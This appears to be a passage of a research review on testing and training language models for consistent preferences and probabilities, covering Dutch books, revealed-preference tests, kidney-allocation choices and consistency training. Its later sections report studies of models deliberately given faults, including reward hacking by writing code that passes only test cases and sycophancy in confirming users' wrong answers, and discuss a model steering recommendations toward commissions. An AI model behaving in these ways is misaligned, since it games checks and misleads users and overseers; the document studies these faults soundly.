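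Gigerenzer draws another objection from Leonard Savage, a founder of subjective expected utility theory. Savage meant his axioms for "small worlds", in which the chooser knows all the options and all their possible consequences. He thought no one could follow them fully when planning a picnic or playing chess. Gigerenzer argues that in the larger worlds where people usually make decisions, simple rules can do better than attempts to calculate expected utility.

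He and his colleagues call a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. One such rule compares two options on the most important feature and moves to the next feature only if they tie. Such rules can lead to circular choices. Yet under certain conditions they make the same predictions as a weighted sum of all the features, and in a study of 51 environments, at least one of those conditions held in 90 to 97 per cent of comparisons. When there is little data to learn from, the simple rule may even be more accurate than the weighted sum.

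The hotel model's rule about price and location produces circular preferences, but it may still lead to good choices in most cities. To find out, a tester would have to identify what the traveller wants, list other rules the model could use, and compare the rules' results on real bookings.

Arkes and colleagues accept that coherence matters in some settings, such as a court that has to treat defendants equally. Legal professionals read a rape case in which the only evidence was a DNA match. When the file stated the test's reliability in conditional probabilities, 45 per cent found the defendant guilty, compared with 32 per cent when it gave the same information as numbers of people. A defendant's freedom shouldn't depend on which format an expert witness prefers. This is a reason to care about consistency even if nobody can make money from inconsistency, and it applies directly to an AI system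 that assesses many people's loans, benefits or medical cases.

### Exploiting a language model

The evidence that incoherence rarely does people much harm is less reassuring for AI. People in the trading experiments learned from their losses, but a language model doesn't learn from one conversation to the next unless its developer retrains it or gives it a memory. An exploiter can also question a copy of the same model until they find a contradiction, then use it against every company that relies on the model.

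According to Andrews (2026), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed that such exploitation is possible by building Dutch books from language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences. They also proposed ways to fix these weaknesses. Andrews takes this work, together with the finding that extra reasoning helps models comply with the axioms, as a sign that violations can have real consequences and that developers can reduce them.

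Researchers can demonstrate that a loss is possible without showing how often it occurs. Andrews and Sarkar's figures for sure profit don't measure this either, because nobody could trade at the probabilities their models stated. How much a business would lose depends on whether its model can commit money, how many trades it can make and whether anyone reviews them. A chatbot that only suggests hotels may mislead a traveller, but the agency can't charge him for each change of mind.

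### Whether next-word predictors must be incoherent

Goldstein makes a stronger claim than any of these studies. He argues that language models are bound to be incoherent across separate conversations because they select answers by how likely the words are. He thinks this procedure can't reliably produce coherent choices, even when the probabilities are perfectly consistent with one another.

Suppose a model's probabilities for its next word reflect uncertainty about which ranking of three actions is the right one:

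| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When the model chooses between A and B, it gives A a probability of 0.6, because two rankings with a total probability of 0.6 put A above B. In the same way, it gives B 0.6 against C, and C 0.6 against A. If it always outputs the most likely answer, its choices form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with possible answers inside one model as the "voters".

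The same thing can happen with probabilities. In this example, A and B can't both happen, and the model is uncertain which of three forecasts is right:

| Probability that the forecast is right | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most likely answers are 30 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and 30 per cent for "A or B". On bets that pay $100, the model would buy A for $30, buy B for $40 and sell "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty could average the forecasts instead, which gives coherent probabilities of 21, 25 and 46 per cent.

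The argument assumes that an ideally rational model's word probabilities respect the meanings of sentences, so that its answers about A, B and "A or B" all reflect one view of the world. It also assumes that the model stays uncertain about its answers on likelihoods and preferences. Goldstein argues that training encourages both, since a model predicts human text better if it respects meaning and spreads its probability over several continuations.

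The second assumption is weaker. If a single ranking has a probability above one half, the most likely answer to every question follows that ranking, and the answers do not form a circle. A model could also do the averaging internally and then give nearly all its probability to the answer "21 per cent". Goldstein considers this possibility but thinks training works against it. Yet GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same stock forecast when asked again, which suggests it had little uncertainty about which number to state. Reasoning models can also calculate an average in writing before they answer. In addition, later training rewards some answers over others instead of only teaching the model to imitate text. Goldstein treats this later training as irrelevant to his argument, but it could change how uncertain the model is.

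A model that draws its answers at random will eventually contradict itself if it has any uncertainty. Testers already measure this random variation, and it can be very small. Goldstein's argument therefore shows one way incoherence can arise, but not that every language model will be incoherent to a degree that matters. He also accepts that a model could in principle be coherent within one conversation.

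Goldstein also thinks that failed tests bear on whether language models have beliefs and desires. When people choose inconsistently, psychologists often explain it as bias or noise that interferes with an underlying preference. Goldstein thinks a language model's word probabilities explain its contradictions better, without supposing that it has preferences. He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from AI systems that turned against them, though he acknowledges that a system that remembered its earlier trades might escape.

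### Whether expected utility is the right standard for AI

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should have to satisfy these axioms. They argue that a utility function can't represent values that have no common scale, and that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory. They add that the theory provides no way to tell which preferences are acceptable. They would rather judge an AI system by standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects help to set.

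On this view, the importance of a failed test depends on what the model is used for. A model that helps a novelist think of plots can recommend a different ending every day. A model that advises people on their benefits should not give two claimants in identical circumstances different answers because one of them phrased the question differently.

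## What a passed test shows about trustworthiness

If a model passes a test based on a representation theorem, its answers could have come from some probability distribution, some utility function or both. As Andrews points out, those same answers cannot then fail another test of the same standard.

Answers that pass one consistency test may still fail another. The purchases of rain and dry-weather claims described earlier satisfied GARP but failed Echenique and Saito's condition. A model can also pass on 25 rounds of purchases and then make a choice in the 26th that is inconsistent with the earlier ones.

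A pass also doesn't show which utility function the model has. Suppose a model prefers hotel A to B, B to C, and A to C. Utilities of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit these choices, and so do 4, 3 and 1. An even chance of A or C has an expected utility of 2.5 in both cases, so the model should prefer that gamble to a certain B if B is worth 2, but not if B is worth 3. We can't tell from the three original choices which option it would take.

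A pass also does not show whether the model's beliefs are true, or how it will answer a new question. If a model gives rain a 70 per cent chance and strong wind a 40 per cent chance, it can coherently give rain and strong wind together any probability from 10 to 40 per cent. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that the new question has a coherent answer, but not that the model will give one.

Andrews accepts these limits and suggests that once a model passes, testers could examine the whole range of beliefs and utility functions that fit its answers.

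### The same wrong answer ten times

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management articles was true. They asked each question ten times in the same words, using GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding.

| Ten answers to the same question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini |
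|---|---|---|
| All correct | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Mixed | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The share of hypotheses with ten identical answers rose from 80.2 to 86.8 per cent, but the number that the model got wrong all ten times stayed the same, at about 100. Asking those questions again would not have alerted a user to the mistakes.

Most of the errors came from a tendency to agree with the hypothesis. When a study had not supported its hypothesis, GPT-3.5 correctly identified this only 13.6 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 mini 16.4 per cent. Overall accuracy was much higher, at 76.5 and 80 per cent respectively, because the studies had supported most of the hypotheses.

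The published percentages show roughly how many. If s is the share of supported hypotheses, and GPT-5 mini got at most all of those right, then

80 ≤ 100 × s + 16.4 × (1 − s)

so s is at least 0.76. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been right at least 76 per cent of the time, and it would have been perfectly repeatable. Cicek and colleagues compare the model with a coin toss, which lowers its 80 per cent to a chance-adjusted 60. Compared with the program, it was at most about 4 points better.

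The study is limited because a hypothesis can be true even if one study fails to support it, and Cicek and colleagues concede that peer review doesn't guarantee that published findings are correct. Both models are also weak by current standards, but stronger models can be consistently wrong too, as Zhang and colleagues found with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Orderly choices from a misread list

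A model can also rank options sensibly but misunderstand which options it should choose from. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies this case mathematically, without experiments. In its example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization. An assistant with a broader idea of economics than the user's might recommend a paper from a political science journal.

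In one of their examples, adapted here to hotels, the assistant prefers hotel A to B and B to C, but it mistakes A for B, B for C and C for A. This might happen if a database column had slipped by one row.

| Hotels on offer | What the assistant reads | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B and C | B |
| B and C | C and A | A |
| A and C | B and A | A |
| A, B and C | B, C and A | A |

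The assistant always recommends the best hotel on the list as it reads it, but a tester who knows the real lists can still spot the fault. The assistant recommends A when only B and C are on offer. It also recommends A from the full list but B when the choice is between A and B. These last two choices together break the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which says that someone who chooses A when B is available should never choose B when A is available. Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations satisfy WARP if and only if they could have come from an assistant that has a fixed ranking and reads every list correctly.

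However, the real assistant may not be reading correctly, as a variation on their example shows. (The variation is not theirs.) Many tests ask a model to answer with a position, such as "1" or "2", instead of a name. The same assistant would then produce these results:

| Hotels on offer | What the assistant reads | Its answer | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B and C | "1" | A |
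| B and C | C and A | "2" | C |
| A and C | B and A | "2" | C |
| A, B and C | B, C and A | "3" | C |

The recorded choices now fit the ranking C, A, B perfectly and satisfy WARP. But C is the hotel the assistant likes least. A traveller with the same tastes would get his least favourite hotel whenever it was available, and no consistency test on these answers could reveal the problem. Asking the assistant to name the hotel it has chosen would reveal it.

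Kops and Tsakas also derive a looser test that allows for some misreading. It assumes only that whatever the assistant sees in a short list, it also sees in any longer list that includes the short one. Recommendations that pass may fit several rankings. For example, an assistant that recommends hotel A from every list may like A best, or it may read every list as containing only A. In the second case, its recommendations give no information about its ranking. Kops and Tsakas point out that an assistant's recommendations can all match what a user wants even though its preferences differ from the user's.

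### Decisive where people are torn

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine language models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney. People had faced the same choices in earlier studies. The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and each model judged every pair 60 times. Overall, 17.3 per cent of people's answers favoured the less popular patient in a pair. For the models in this comparison, the figure ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 per cent.

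Disagreement among people doesn't prove that any one person hesitated, because they could hold firm but different views. The researchers therefore added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped a coin more often than the other models but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin with an answer such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" affected some models, but all of them still rarely chose that answer.

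Several models also each seemed to follow a single overriding rule. In another experiment, patients were young or old, drank rarely or often, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People generally put age first too, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank often and had skin cancer in remission.

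A rule like DeepSeek's easily passes a test for circular preferences. Suppose a model gives a patient 4 points for being young, 2 for drinking rarely and 1 for having no other major health problem, then chooses the patient with more points. It always chooses the younger patient, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. Its choices can't form a circle, because they follow the patients' point totals.

Some tests would penalise a model for hesitating. Tak and colleagues counted a model as violating completeness when it called two options incomparable. A model that chose at random in close cases would also produce some circular preferences.

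Hesitation isn't always wise, though. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article, Fetzer (2026) quotes the study's leader, Hadi Hosseini, as saying that people may be indecisive because "they don't want to accept agency". The participants had no specified medical training, and the cases left out most of what a transplant team would consider. A hospital also has to give the kidney to someone. But if a model answers hard cases as firmly as easy ones, a doctor gets no warning that a case needs more thought.

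Dickerson and colleagues tried to correct this by training four open models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. The models became better at predicting people's choices and flipped coins more often, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice. When the person had flipped a coin, the models made a choice more than 75 per cent of the time.

### Trust and trustworthiness

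Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, also distinguish both from how trustworthy a system seems and from whether people act on its advice. In one study they describe, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

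Consistency tests measure a model's answers, so they can provide evidence of whether the model is trustworthy, but not of whether a good score makes people trust it. A company that advertised a perfect CCEI might win more trust than the score justifies, since a program that always splits its budget in half would also score perfectly.

Psychologists often divide a person's trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. One can ask similar questions about an AI adviser's competence, predictability and aims.

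A failed test is evidence against competence when it shows that at least one of a model's beliefs is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence for competence. More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but a program that answers "true" to every question is perfectly consistent even when its answers are wrong.

A passed consistency test is mainly evidence that a model is predictable. If a model ranks hotels the same way regardless of order, wording and time of asking, a travel company can reasonably expect it to rank them the same way tomorrow. The company has less reason to expect consistency on a new kind of decision, and even less if the tester used only one question format.

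Passing a consistency test shows almost nothing about whether a model's aims are good. A model that always recommended the hotel paying the highest commission would be consistent, but it would serve travellers worse than a model that did so only occasionally. Some philosophers argue that trusting an AI system makes no sense, because trust involves expecting goodwill and a machine has none. Even if they are right, users need to know whose interests a model's recommendations serve.

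Integrity partly means acting on the principles one states, which a tester can check. If a model's stated principle is never to recommend a hotel because of commission, the tester can raise one hotel's commission and see whether the recommendation changes. This compares the model's description of itself with its behaviour, so it can reveal a false description even when the recommendations are consistent with one another.

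### Rewarding a model for consistency

Developers can also use these tests to train models. Andrews proposes generating artificial choice problems, collecting the model's answers, calculating a penalty for contradictions, and training the model to reduce that penalty. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest guaranteed loss, L. For purchases, it is 1 − CCEI, and for purchases of claims it is 1 − E. Measures that change gradually suit training because a slightly better set of answers can receive a slightly smaller penalty.

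Andrews suggests having a second model look for problems that the first is likely to fail. He would also describe each problem in several ways and penalise the first model if its answer depends on the wording. No one has to supply correct answers, but he presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for training models on how their answers relate to one another. Standard training scores each answer separately. They would add a function that scores a group of answers together, such as 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. They describe three ways to use it:

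- Developers can make consistency a strict requirement and look for the best model that meets it.
- They can add the consistency score to the usual training score, multiplied by a weight λ.
- They can find the consistent pattern of answers closest to the model's present one and train the model towards it.

In all three, they keep the usual score, which depends on correct answers or some other outside standard. They do this "to prevent trivial solutions", and a simple example shows why. Suppose one model is right 80 per cent of the time and contradicts itself on 20 per cent of pairs of questions. A second model answers "yes" to everything, so it never contradicts itself on paraphrased questions, but it is right only 60 per cent of the time. With the second method, their scores are

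first model: 0.8 − 0.2λ

second model: 0.6

If the weight λ is above 1, training favours the model that always says "yes". If training didn't include the usual score, it would favour that model at any positive λ.

Andrews's penalties also have trivial solutions, although he doesn't discuss these particular ones. Given four possible outcomes, a model could assign 25 per cent to each, 50 per cent to any two and 75 per cent to any three, and its L would be zero whatever the outcomes were. The half-and-half spending rule would also bring the penalty to zero for both kinds of purchase.

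Training can also remove a contradiction without making a model safer. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model so that the rules it states predict its behaviour. If a model's stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request but it complies with one, training can either make it refuse such requests or loosen the stated rule. Both changes make the model's self-description accurate, but if the request is dangerous, only the first makes the model safer.

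### When agreement strengthens a fault

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether consistency training reduces or worsens faults in AI models. They applied seven training methods to 108 models deliberately given faults. One method had the model answer in three formats and kept an answer only if the standard-format answer matched at least one of the other two. Another had the model draft an answer, revise it and then learn from the revision.

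The results depended on the fault. Some models had learned to cheat on tasks, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Two of the methods reduced this cheating in 80 per cent of runs. Other models gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. Two methods reduced this behaviour in about three quarters of runs.

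Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, usually got worse after training. The test was whether a model would confirm a user's wrong answer, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Training reduced sycophancy in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training tends to weaken faults that appear only sometimes and to strengthen stable ones. They also prove a result about methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are sycophantic, and these always score higher than the honest ones. If the method picks the best of three, the chance of a sycophantic answer rises to

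1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

If sycophantic answers always score lower, the chance of picking one falls to 0.4³, or 0.064. In practice, choosing among answers was probably not the main cause of the changes, since much of the improvement in unstable faults also appeared when the researchers trained each model on its own answers without selecting among them. Selection and revision did contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

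Pres and colleagues describe sycophancy as an inconsistency, because the model's answer changes with the user's opinion. On this view, the remedy is to train a model to give the same answer whether or not the user has expressed an opinion. Two of Africa and Mani's seven methods trained models this way, but they too made sycophancy worse more often than better. The researchers tested models with artificial faults, so their percentages may not apply to ordinary models. The results still show that developers can't assume consistency training is harmless.

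### Whether the score keeps its meaning

Training on real outcomes can make a model more consistent even when the training doesn't reward consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) based forecasting questions on news articles. Each answer had to be a non-numerical term of at most three words from the article, but the trained model's probabilities contradicted one another less, as described earlier.

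Greater accuracy limits how incoherent a model's probabilities can be. For example, if its probabilities for rain and for a dry day are each within 2 percentage points of the truth, their sum must lie between 96 and 104 per cent.

Training on consistent data can also improve accuracy. Andrews, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP, and it became substantially better at predicting consumers' choices. This may have worked because real consumers come close to satisfying GARP, so the artificial data also contained accurate information about them.

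Once developers train a model on a consistency score, the score may become a worse guide to the model's accuracy. Consistency and accuracy probably went together in the forecasting studies because better models are better at both, but a model trained on the score can become consistent without learning anything about the world. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured the link between consistency and accuracy before and after such training. The score still correctly describes how consistent the model's answers are, so an L of zero still means that nobody can build a Dutch book from them.

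The closest evidence comes from a program that Paleka and colleagues used to correct forecasts. The corrected forecasts were more consistent but not reliably more accurate. Consistency improved most on the negation check, then on paraphrases, and least on the law of total probability. Repeating the correction increased the gains in consistency. Training might have different effects, since it changes the model itself.

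Developers who train on a consistency score could reserve some kinds of question for testing. This would show whether the model had learned a general rule, but not whether the rule was a good one. A model that gave every outcome an equal probability would pass on most new lists of outcomes. A tester could catch it by splitting an outcome in two, because the model's probability for a dry day would fall from a half to a third when "rain or snow" became "rain" and "snow". The half-and-half spending rule would pass at any prices, so the tester could find its fault only by asking whether the customer wanted what the model bought.
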